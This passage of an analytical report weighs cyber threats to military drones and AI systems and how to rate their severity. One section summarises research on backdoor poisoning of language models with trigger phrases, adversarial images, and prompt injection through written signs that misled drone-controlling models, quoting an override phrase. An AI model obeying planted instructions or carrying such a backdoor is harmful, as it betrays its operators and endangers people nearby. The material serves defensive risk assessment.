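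If the reports are true, the number of machines at risk depends on how the captor uses captured drones. If a workshop connects them all to the same computer, one infected drone could infect that computer and, through it, every drone programmed there afterwards. Using captured drones only for spare parts would avoid most of the danger.

### Attacks on the AI model

An AI model can be the most widely shared part because it is so easy to copy. A drone may use one model to recognise vehicles, and a headquarters may use another to summarise reports. Any flaw in a model is also present in every copy. An adversary can exploit this by corrupting the model's training data, giving the finished model input it will misinterpret, or hiding instructions in the material it processes.

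Corrupted training data can teach a model to respond wrongly to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a painted mark. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests may miss the problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 corrupted documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

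This is strong evidence that adding clean data does not by itself reduce the danger. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team controlled the training. An adversary who wanted a drone to overlook one type of tank would have to get the right images into its training set and hope that later training did not remove the effect.

An adversary can design inputs that a model will misread because it recognises things differently from people. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. People seldom make this mistake, so it is hard for a crew to predict when the model will fail.

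Language models are vulnerable to hostile instructions because they receive orders and data in the same form. If an agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, reads "ignore the previous orders" in a captured document, it may treat those words as an order. The same can happen with words in a picture. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* by placing written signs in view of models that helped control drones and vehicles. In one task, a simulated drone had to find a safe roof for an emergency landing, and an unsafe roof had a sign marking it as safe to land on. In another, the drone's software had to identify a particular vehicle from the air.

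The signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of trials in the aerial search, 81.8 percent in a driving task and 68.1 percent in the landing task. In indoor tests on a small robotic car, printed signs worked against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in more than 87 percent of trials. Newer models may resist these signs better, but the experiment does not show whether they do.

### From digital tests to the field

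In a digital test, a researcher can change an image exactly as planned. In the field, the camera sees the altered object from changing distances and angles, in poor light and through smoke, and other sensors may give conflicting readings. Success in a digital test is a reason to run a field test, but it does not measure how often the attack would work in battle.

Road vehicles provide some of the best evidence on this difference. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against one function of one car, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. One reason was that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attacker has to hide it during the whole approach. A drone that tracks a target over many video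 frames may have a similar advantage.

Other attacks do work outdoors. *FlyTrap* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one against drones that follow a person by camera. A pattern on an umbrella made the drone misjudge the distance and fly close enough for someone to capture it or make it crash. The attack worked on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. Military surveillance drones that follow people or vehicles in the same way could also be vulnerable, although a military model might react differently to the pattern.

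These experiments all used civilian machines, simulations or general-purpose models. An adversary attacking a military model would usually lack a copy to practise on, unless spies had stolen one. Most small strike drones run simple recognition software that does not take written orders, so hidden instructions are a greater danger to the language models that help staff read intelligence and plan missions. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the SABER program to build a red team that can test AI on battlefield systems. The chance that these attacks would work against a fielded weapon will remain largely unknown until such teams publish results.

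An altered object, such as a truck with a pattern on it, may fool any drone that uses the same AI model, but only while the object is in that drone's view. Corrupted training data or a false update can reach the whole fleet without the adversary placing anything in front of the drones.

### Could hacked weapons turn on their own side?

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons create a new risk of mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack friendly forces before people can stop them. In his account, the risk arises because the weapons share a flaw and no human approves each target. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same moment, but identical weapons running identical software could. A soldier might also dismiss a radio order to attack friendly troops as an enemy trick, whereas a weapon may have no way to check whether the order is genuine.

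He measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long correction takes. He compares weapons that hunt for radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that explodes on impact, can search for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

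Scharre's main example of what people contribute is the Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, which made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements in that war. Human crews failed to prevent the deaths both times, but they then stopped the system and kept the same fault from causing more. Scharre thinks a version that nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

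Range, time and ammunition also put a ceiling on the damage. A useful estimate is:

wrong attacks ≤ the smallest of (weapons in reach of friendly targets × shots per weapon) and (attack rate × time until someone stops them)

If 100 hijacked drones carry one warhead each and only 30 can reach friendly troops, they can make at most 30 wrong attacks, which would still be a disaster for those troops. If they make two attacks a minute and the owner can stop them after ten minutes, the limit falls to 20. Short-range weapons with one warhead are therefore much less dangerous in this respect than long-range drones with full magazines. Scharre's method already includes these limits, so they refine his argument more than they refute it.

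The American defence research organisation CNA (2018) was less worried. It judged that the commonly voiced concerns about AI and autonomy in war involved little real risk of fratricide or civilian deaths, because they left out either the state of the technology or the larger process that controls the use of force. That judgment covers autonomy in general and predates the arrival in Ukraine of drones that choose their own targets. That larger process also offers little protection once a drone has no link to its operators.

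Turning weapons on their owner is also harder than disabling them. The adversary would need to change how the weapons choose targets, keep the change hidden through testing and have it take effect when friendly forces were within reach. To disable the weapons, the adversary would only need to stop something essential from working. This is consistent with the public cases, in which attacks on Viasat, the 1001 servers and Quantum Systems interrupted services or grounded drones but did not make weapons attack their owner. A shared compromise could cause mass fratricide, but it is more likely to suddenly disable a whole fleet.

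### The supplier as a point of control

A supplier, like an intruder, may be able to change what its product does. Maathuis and Cools (2025) warn in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* that states without a way to govern their AI models risk losing control of them to foreign or corporate actors. An American court considered a version of this problem in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to exclude its language model, Claude.

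Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that one of the department's reasons was Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its safeguards. Another was that an Anthropic executive had asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. A Pentagon official said the questions raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but media reports it submitted said it had raised concerns about the raid in Venezuela.

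The appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that Hegseth could exclude the company entirely without examining every possible use of Claude, and that he had done so because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

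Anthropic argued on technical grounds that it could not interfere with a model the military already had. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, report its position that it loses access once the department deploys Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that the model the military would need in three months would be totally different, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

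A supplier without remote access cannot switch off an installed copy of its model, but a customer who needs the next version still depends on how the supplier trains it. The military would depend on any other company in a similar way, so replacing Claude everywhere with one competitor's model would again leave it with a single supplier.

Anthropic argued that the law targets sabotage, not a supplier that openly states its terms. Its lawyer said Hegseth had to look for less intrusive measures and that the government could decline to buy the model, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic also called the decision retaliation for its views. It pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using the model, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's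 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This weakens the claim that the danger was urgent, although a department may need time to remove even a risky product it relies on.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluding that it covers deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

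In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The appeals court said it did not disagree with the district court's conclusions about the narrower law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

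The ruling settles, for now, what risk the law allows the Pentagon to act on. It is not evidence that Anthropic sabotaged or disabled anything, and the majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. A supplier that openly refuses a use is not an adversary, so the dispute is not a security compromise. But an intruder who gained access to a supplier's training or release systems could exploit the same dependence by secretly altering its models, and every customer who installed the next version would receive the changes.

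### How severe is a shared compromise?

The risk of injury depends on whether the machines stop working or do something dangerous. If a bad update grounds 100 surveillance drones, the troops they were watching over may be in danger. If it changes how armed drones choose targets, the drones can kill people, within the limits of their range and ammunition. Losing many drones at once can also harm a mission more than losing the same number separately, because a commander can replace a single lost drone but may have no replacements if the same fault disables them all.

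This harm differs from others in the number of machines it affects. An assessor should count every machine that shares the compromised part, including machines in storage and those belonging to allies, then subtract any that never received the bad version. The count should cover all brands, since several makers may use the same component or control program.

A disabled server may be running again within days, but removing malicious firmware from thousands of drones takes much longer, particularly if someone has to connect each one to a trusted computer. A model trained on corrupted data may need retraining, and its owner may not know which data to remove. Crews quickly notice when a whole fleet stops, but a hidden trigger can go unnoticed until the adversary uses it, and by then every machine may have the flaw.

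An adversary can also use an update server or a supplier's network for later attacks, because it contains customer lists, software versions and sometimes signing keys, and customers expect to receive files from it. After an intrusion, the owner has to decide whether to trust the next update, including the one meant to repair the damage.

A false update that sends many drones off course carries a greater risk of escalation than a single stray drone. A neighbouring government may believe that one drone crossed its border by accident, but 60 crossing together will look as if their owner sent them. The owner may be unable to prove a cyber intrusion before that government responds.

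## Comparing the harms on one scale

A bad update that grounds a fleet, a stolen password and a warhead that lands in the wrong country cause very different kinds of harm. A force still has to decide which compromise to worry about most, because its money and specialists are limited. Several official rating schemes can help, although none covers all seven severity questions.

### Official rating schemes

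A hypothetical case shows how the schemes differ. An intruder uses a flaw in a command-post program to stop an air defence battery from launching interceptors for six hours. No attack comes during that time, and the repair costs $40,000.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the US military's standard for preventing accidents, which it calls mishaps. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could partly disable someone for life, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and negligible below that. Environmental damage has its own thresholds. The assessor also picks a probability level, from frequent to improbable, and looks up the severity and probability in a matrix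 that rates the risk as high, serious, medium or low.

By this standard, the six-hour outage is negligible, because nobody was hurt and the repair was cheap. Even if severity includes what might have happened, the standard on a strict reading leaves out anyone a missile might have killed, because it defines a mishap as unintentional harm and an enemy means its missiles to kill. It also limits monetary loss to such things as repairs, cleanup, injuries and fines, so a stolen password would be negligible too. Its top category has no upper limit, so the loss of a $10 million drone that sinks without hurting anyone falls in the same category as a missile strike on a barracks.

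These limits are reasonable for a standard about accidents, and the armed services can formally approve their own definitions, which could include mission loss. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon safety officials, reported in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that the Pentagon had amended the standard in September 2023 to address harm to civilians. They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition might follow, but they did not say whether mission loss was one of the gaps.

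NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, is better suited to the outage. It separately rates the possible effects of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. An effect is high if it could kill someone or leave an organisation unable to perform one of its main functions. A battery that cannot launch interceptors has lost its main function, so the outage has a high availability rating even if the repair costs little.

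When a system holds several kinds of data, FIPS 199 assigns it the highest rating among them for each security property. In one example, a control system distributes power to a large military installation. Its sensor data rates high for integrity and availability, and its office records rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could also reveal how the system works.

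FIPS 200, a companion standard to FIPS 199, reduces a system to its single highest rating, though people sometimes attribute this step to FIPS 199 itself. FIPS 199 also excludes national security systems, which include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from CNSS, the US government committee responsible for those systems, adopts the three separate ratings and rejects the single one. Separate ratings make it easier to match protections to the danger. For example, a decoy drone may have to work reliably when used but carry no secrets, and a single rating of high would lead its owner to spend money protecting worthless data.

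Both documents still have only three levels, so "high" covers both a single death and a thousand deaths. Neither scale includes the risk of escalation. The standard sets of protections in the CNSS instruction assume a general-purpose, networked system with several users and information that lasts. A small drone with one operator that is expected to last only a few flights fits these assumptions poorly, and CNSS requires owners of such systems to adapt the protections.

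The nonprofit FIRST maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Under FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score describes the flaw itself. Users can refine it with information about current threats and their own equipment. Until they do, the score reflects the worst case for both.

Many organisations never adjust a flaw's base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for their own circumstances. NVD, the US government's public database of software flaws, supplies base scores but does not assess how a flaw would affect a particular organisation. Its score for the command-post flaw would be the same whether the program ran on a training computer or controlled the interceptors. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that base scores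 alone lack this context. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also lists supplemental ratings for safety and recovery, but these do not change the score. CVSS is useful for deciding which of 500 flaws to repair first on similar computers, but it cannot compare a flaw with jamming, which may not exploit a software flaw.

Mission-based cyber risk assessment, which the Pentagon uses in developing and testing weapons, comes closest to what an assessor needs. The team starts with a mission, such as defending an airfield until dawn, lists the functions it requires, and traces the computers and links each function depends on. The team then works out what would happen to the mission if an adversary read, altered or blocked each computer or link. In a common version, the cyber table top, one group explains how it would carry out the mission and another plays the adversary and proposes attacks. Under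 this method, the severity of the six-hour outage would depend on what the battery was defending that night.

The quality of the result depends on who takes part, because the team cannot rate an attack that nobody thinks of. The method also measures harm by its effect on the owner's mission. For Ukraine's planners, a drone that hits a Latvian oil depot instead of a Russian refinery is one failed strike, and an assessment of their mission could easily leave out the damage in Latvia.

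### How researchers have sorted drone threats

In *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Best, Schmid and colleagues (2020) sort threats by whether the drone is the target of a cyberattack or the means of carrying one out, and by whether it belongs to the defender's side or to someone else. For example, stealing data from a police drone is an attack on a friendly drone, while a hostile drone that infects home Wi-Fi networks is a cyber weapon.

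They look for specific threats using STRIDE, a checklist from software design. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Spoofing has a wider meaning here and covers any false identity. Repudiation means denying responsibility, as when an operator crashes a drone on purpose and blames the network. Elevation of privilege means gaining unauthorised powers, such as by posing as the drone's legitimate controller.

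STRIDE helps an owner notice attacks that are easy to overlook, but it is a poor way to add up harm, because one attack can fall into several categories. Best and colleagues describe how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gained full access to a consumer drone's files in flight and thought that deleting them all would probably make the drone crash. The RAND study classes the attack as elevation of privilege, tampering and information disclosure, so an assessor who scored each category separately could count the same crash three times.

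The RAND study found that denial of service and spoofing were the most common attacks in the literature, but it drew no conclusions about which threats are most likely or deserve priority. Researchers publish attacks that they can test on drones they can buy, so these counts are weak evidence of what an enemy would do to a military drone.

The study's point about "unknowable risk", which a compromise creates when the operator is unaware of it, is more useful for judging severity. In one of its examples, a drone scans cargo at a port and sends back a false "safe" reading. If the drone had broken down instead, the inspectors would know they still had to check the cargo.

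Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi (2017), in *The Vulnerable Architecture of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, come closer to a ranking. They set out to assess how likely different attacks on large military drones such as the Predator and Reaper are, and their table lists the least capable attacker who could carry out each one. They think an individual could watch a drone's video, and an individual or a terrorist organisation could block its link. In their view, replacing the video with false pictures would take a company's resources, and GPS spoofing or hacking the control station's computers would take a state's.

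The ability to carry out an attack is only part of its likelihood, because an attacker also needs a reason and an opportunity. Millions of people may be able to intercept an unencrypted signal and never try, while one hostile state may attack control stations every week. The estimates are also rough. University researchers had already moved a drone with false GPS signals in 2012, although it was a small civilian model. The historical example given of a state-level attack on a control station is the virus at Creech Air Force Base, but no public evidence ties that virus to a state.

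Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi call the interception of video one of the "most worrisome" attacks, but they also write that the consequences would be "far more significant" if the hacker reached the controls. These claims are compatible because interception is worrying partly for how easy it is, while losing the controls is worse if it happens. A single ranking combines ease and severity, so readers can't tell which of them put an attack high on the list.

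They leave out small drones, arguing that heavy protection would cancel the advantages of a light, cheap aircraft. That argument makes sense for one small drone but less sense for thousands with the same flaw, because the adversary could disable them all at once.

### Five harms and seven questions

Two assessors can mean quite different things by "low", "medium" and "high", so it helps to define these words before rating anything. The limits below are a matter of judgement, and an assessor can change them as long as the same limits apply to every harm.

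| Severity question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Probably nobody | Up to about a dozen people | More than about a dozen |
| Mission loss | The task continues | One task fails | A whole force or function stops |
| Number of machines | One | Several in one area | A fleet, or every machine of one type |
| Duration | Hours | Days or weeks | Months or years |
| Time until noticed | Hours | Days | Weeks or longer |
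| Further attacks made possible | Few | Some, mostly on similar systems | Many, or much more damaging ones |
| Risk of escalation | Governments usually let it pass | Protests or threats | Fighting could start or spread |

With these limits, a serious but realistic case of each harm rates as follows.

| Severity question | Takeover of one vehicle | Diverted weapon | Data theft | Disabled defence | Shared compromise |
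|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Medium: a drone crash in South Korea killed one person | Medium: one warhead can hit a home | Medium: an ambush in Lebanon killed 12 | High: one missed missile killed 28 at Dhahran | Medium: troops lose their cover, and wrong attacks are possible |
| Mission loss | Medium: one vehicle's task fails | Medium: the strike misses its target | Medium: a raid may find an empty house | High: incoming weapons get through | High: a fleet may stop with no replacements |
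| Number of machines | Low: usually one | Medium: a false signal misleads every receiver it reaches | High: a stolen design covers every copy | Medium: often one battery, sometimes a network | High: every machine with the same part |
| Duration | Medium: a captured vehicle needs replacing | Medium: repairs and disputes outlast the alert | High: designs stay useful for years | Low: an hour can be enough | Medium: cleaning a fleet takes weeks |
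| Time until noticed | Low: the video freezes or the vehicle fails to arrive | Low: radar or an explosion usually reveals it | High: the Predator thefts came to light through captured laptops | Medium: a silent fault can wait for the next attack | High: a hidden trigger can wait for months |
| Further attacks made possible | Medium: the captor can study the vehicle | Medium: the flight reveals how a country responds | High: keys and passwords open other systems | High: bombers can destroy the blinded radars | High: customers trust the next update |
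| Risk of escalation | Low: unless the vehicle crosses a border | High: an ally may think it is under attack | Low: governments expect spying | High: it can look like the start of a war | Medium: many strays at once look deliberate |

Data theft, disabled defences and shared compromises each have four high ratings, but the only high rating all three share is for further attacks. Adding up the ratings would make these harms look almost equal, although one may kill dozens of people in a minute and another may give away a design over ten years. The pattern of ratings is more informative than any total, and it also shows what could change the result. An armed drone over a crowded town would raise the injury rating for takeover to high, while a disabled defence with nothing to defend would have a low injury rating.

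Some entries are better supported than others. The injury ratings for theft and disabled defences are based on actual deaths, although a software fault, not an adversary, caused those at Dhahran. The injury rating for a shared compromise is a judgement, because no hacked fleet is publicly known to have attacked its owner's troops.

### A worked example

To rank harms by number, an assessor needs a common unit. In this invented example, one unit is the loss of an ordinary surveillance drone, and the force faces three possible compromises:

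- A is the takeover of one armed drone.
- B is the theft of data about the whole fleet.
- C is an attack that disables the interceptors for six hours.

The expected yearly loss is the average over many years:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance × average loss when it happens

The loss from C is 5 units if no missile or drone attack comes during the outage and 200 if one does. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent, the average loss from an outage is:

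0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 200 = 24.5

| Compromise | Yearly chance | Average loss | Expected yearly loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: armed drone taken over | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| B: fleet data stolen | 0.20 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| C in peacetime: 10% chance of attack | 0.05 | 24.5 | 1.2 | 200 |
| C in wartime: 60% chance of attack | 0.05 | 122 | 6.1 | 200 |

Disabled defences rank first by worst-case loss, followed by drone takeover and then data theft. Data theft ranks first by expected loss in peacetime, followed by disabled defences and then drone takeover. In wartime, disabled defences rank first by both measures.

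The ranking depends mostly on *p*, the chance of an attack during the outage. The expected yearly loss from C is 0.05 × (5 + 195*p*), so C overtakes A when *p* reaches about 8 percent and overtakes B at about 14 percent. The peacetime figure of 10 percent is close to both thresholds, and a small error in it would change the order. The wartime ranking of C above A is much less sensitive to error, because A would match C only if A's yearly chance were 0.12, six times the estimate.

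The right value of *p* is the chance of an attack given that somebody has deliberately disabled the interceptors. An assessor who uses the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is likely to set *p* too low, because an adversary who disables interceptors usually has a reason. Even in peacetime, the right value could be well above 14 percent.

The yearly chances are also uncertain. There are too few public incidents to tell whether the chance of an armed takeover is 0.02 or 0.04, and at 0.04, A would have an expected loss of 2.0 and rank first in peacetime. Trying a low and a high value for each input is better than arguing over one estimate. The assessor can rely on the ranking if it stays the same across those values; otherwise, the harms are too close to rank.

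The unit involves a moral choice, because someone has to decide how many drones a death is worth. Suppose that deaths account for 30 of the 50 units in A, 150 of the 200 in C and none in B. An assessor who gives each death twice as much weight gets 1.6 for A, 1.6 for B and about 2.0 for C. That change alone puts C first, even in peacetime. It is therefore wise to report expected deaths separately, next to the total.

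Expected loss is a good guide to losses that happen fairly often and that a force can absorb, such as small thefts of data, but a poor one when the force could not recover, since there may be no later years to average the loss over. If harms are compared by worst loss instead, the worst case has to be one that the adversary could realistically cause, because somebody can always imagine a bigger disaster.

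### When takeover, theft or a disabled defence is worst

A single takeover is usually less severe than its reputation suggests, although it can be the worst harm of all for the people below the drone. Many people would rank takeover as the worst harm because an enemy in control of a weapon could kill with it. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi suggest that a terrorist group without aircraft of its own would have a strong incentive to use someone else's drone in this way. To do so, the group would need a heavy or armed drone, people within its reach, the ability to direct it and an owner who cannot stop it, and these four conditions rarely occur together. Steering a drone precisely is hard, many drones carry no weapon, and there is no public case of an adversary firing another force's armed drone.

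Data theft is the worst of the three harms if the owner does not find out and the data stays useful for a long time, covers many machines and reaches someone able to act on it. Those conditions are more likely to hold for a long-serving bomber than for a cheap attack drone. An intruder can keep learning for longer by not breaking anything, since damage would alert the owner. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi quote a Pentagon official who said of a sophisticated adversary that "it's to his advantage to keep your network up and running".

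Armed forces have traditionally put great weight on secrets. Kaasen and colleagues, the Norwegian researchers who attacked a military ground vehicle, argue that the safety effects of cyberattacks are "equally critical as the loss of classified data". This is a sensible correction for machines that can run people over. As a general rule, though, treating the two harms as equal is no better supported than any other fixed ranking, because which is worse depends on the vehicle and the secret.

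Disabling a defence does the most harm when an attack is coming, the defended place is valuable and nothing else can stop the attack. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm is much smaller. If fighters or a neighbouring battery can cover the gap, the outage may cost only fuel and overtime. If no attack comes, the main cost may be the repair.

For a country that is at war or expects an attack, a disabled defence should rank first unless that defence has good backups. In a long peace, data theft is more likely to cause the greater loss, because it can continue for years and leave the force weaker when a war starts. Takeover should rank first for particular machines, such as an armed drone that regularly flies over a city. A shared flaw can make any of these harms worse, so the assessor should consider how many machines it affects before ranking the harms.

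### Chains of harm

One of these harms can also lead to another. Suppose an adversary steals a maintenance password and uses it to plant malicious software on a drone and take control of it. When the drone returns to base and its crew connects it to a network, the software spreads to the air defence command post and blocks the interceptors just before a missile attack. No public incident has followed this whole path, but an assessor who rates only the password theft would miss most of the possible damage.

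Best and colleagues recommend tracing such sequences with the cybersecurity kill chain, which divides an attack into reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and final actions. An owner who detects the adversary at an early stage usually suffers less disruption and pays less for repairs. Best and colleagues apply the chain to a proposal by researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology, in which a drone flies over a city three times, first to survey the Wi-Fi networks, then to break into the weak ones, and finally to take control of computers connected to them. The drone is unharmed, and all the losses occur elsewhere.

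To estimate the likelihood of a chain, the assessor multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step *given that the one before it has succeeded*. In the invented example, thefts have a yearly chance of 0.20. Suppose that one theft in ten leads to a takeover and that one of those takeovers in four disables the interceptors:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005, or once in 200 years

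Multiplying the separate yearly chances of B, A and C gives a very different answer:

0.20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years

The second calculation's answer is 25 times too low because it treats the compromises as unrelated. An adversary who has a working password is far more likely to take over a drone than an adversary who doesn't.

When one attack leads to another, it is also easy to count a loss twice. In these figures every takeover starts with a theft, since a tenth of thefts lead to takeover and a tenth of 0.20 is 0.02, the yearly figure for all takeovers. An assessor might include the later takeovers in the harm from each theft, which gives 8 + 0.10 × 50 = 13 units and an expected yearly loss of 0.20 × 13 = 2.6. That is a fair estimate of the combined loss from thefts and takeovers. But adding another 1.0 for takeover would raise the total to 3.6 and count the same drones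 twice.

Assessors can avoid this by recording each loss once, at the step where it happens. The theft then accounts for 1.6 units and the takeover for 1.0. However, the value of preventing thefts should include the takeovers that would no longer happen, which brings it to about 2.6 units. It could be less if the adversary would find another way in. NIST applies similar reasoning to password files and encryption keys, which it wants organisations to protect as strictly as the most sensitive data on the same system.

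Double counting can also happen without a chain. The price of a drone partly reflects the missions it would have flown, so an assessor who adds its full price to the value of all its future missions counts part of the loss twice. If a replacement arrives after three weeks, the loss is the price of the replacement plus the value of the missions missed in those three weeks. Two headquarters may also report the same crash, one as a lost aircraft and the other as a failed patrol.

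### Common rating errors

Incidents that look dramatic on television, such as the capture of a drone, tend to get higher ratings than those broadcasters can't show, such as the copying of a password list. Publicity can cause harm by embarrassing a government or encouraging other attackers, but the assessor should rate that harm separately. It helps to answer the seven questions in writing before reading the press coverage, or at least before reading the attacker's announcement.

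People also judge harm by the machine itself and forget what depends on it. MIL-STD-882E makes this mistake more likely when an assessor considers only repair costs. The drones that hit the Latvian oil depot did little physical damage, but a defence minister lost his job as a result. A cheap radio relay may be the only link between a command post and its launchers.

Some ratings leave out how long a harm lasts. Suppose that an outage does 2 units of harm an hour for six hours, while a data theft does only 0.1 units a day but goes unnoticed for 200 days. The theft does more harm in total, 20 units to 12, but a rating based only on the first day would show the outage as far worse. A longer-lasting harm isn't always worse, though, because an attack during those six hours could make the outage far more harmful than the theft.

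The most scientific-looking error is to multiply ranks as if they were measurements, as many risk tables do with severity and likelihood ranks from 1 to 5. The ranks only give an order, so a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2. Suppose each step up in severity means ten times the loss, from 1 unit at rank 1 to 10,000 at rank 5, and each step up in likelihood means ten times the chance, starting from 0.001 a year at rank 1.

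| Harm | Severity rank | Likelihood rank | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 5 (10,000 units) | 1 (0.001) | 5 | 10 units |
| Occasional nuisance | 2 (10 units) | 3 (0.1) | 6 | 1 unit |

The nuisance gets the higher score although its expected loss is ten times smaller. MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix instead of multiplying, but a matrix also loses information. The standard assigns the same risk level, "serious", to a remote chance of a death and to frequent accidents that each make someone miss a day of work. Assessors who have real estimates of loss and likelihood should use them directly, with a range for each. If they have only ranks, they should report severity and likelihood side by side without multiplying them.

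## Choosing protections for each kind of harm

Some protections make a compromise less likely, and others limit the damage when one happens. A force that expects an attack, and so ranks disabled defences as the most serious harm, should buy different protections from one that mostly fears data theft during a long peace.

| Harm | Reduces likelihood | Reduces severity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
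| Takeover of one vehicle | Authenticated commands, fibre-optic guidance | A failsafe that suits the location, a separate step before firing | Key management, weight, shorter range |
| Diverted weapon | Encrypted navigation signals, inertial and camera checks | Routes away from borders, a warhead that disarms when its position is doubtful | Better sensors, longer flights, more duds |
| Data theft | Encrypted links and storage | Storing less, changing keys often, erasure | Lost video when keys don't match, lost evidence |
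| Disabled defence | Separated networks | Manual fallback, cover from neighbours, rehearsed recovery | Spare equipment, training time |
| Shared compromise | Signed updates, machine-checked software | Staged updates, varied suppliers | Slower repairs, extra spares and training |

### Commands that an adversary cannot forge

On an authenticated command link, the control station adds a short code to every order. It calculates the code from the order, a counter and a secret key that the vehicle also holds. The vehicle repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. The counter lets the vehicle reject a genuine order that an adversary has recorded and sent again. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an adversary who made a million guesses a second for a year would have roughly one chance in 600,000 of getting the vehicle to accept a false order.

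Encryption hides the content of an order, but some forms of it let an adversary alter a message without being able to read it, so a command link also needs authentication. The authentication code takes up little radio capacity. Managing the keys is a greater burden, because a vehicle with the wrong key will reject orders from its own crew.

Authentication does not stop jamming. It also fails against an intruder in the control station, whose false orders go out with genuine codes. The owner of an armed vehicle can limit the harm by requiring a second key, held by another person on a separate computer, before the vehicle will fire.

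### Navigation that resists false signals

Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, compare defences against spoofing by effect and cost. An adversary who cannot forge encrypted military signals can still rebroadcast genuine ones. In the simplest version of this attack, the victim's receiver calculates the location of the adversary's antenna instead of its own, and its clock runs slightly late. More elaborate equipment can produce other positions, but the copied signals still arrive late, so an accurate onboard clock gives the vehicle another way to detect them.

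Encryption does not help a receiver when jamming blocks the signal. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported, from confidential Ukrainian assessments, that fewer than 10 percent of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets under Russian jamming. A vehicle therefore needs a way to navigate without satellites. It should also not switch to unencrypted civilian signals without checking them against another source.

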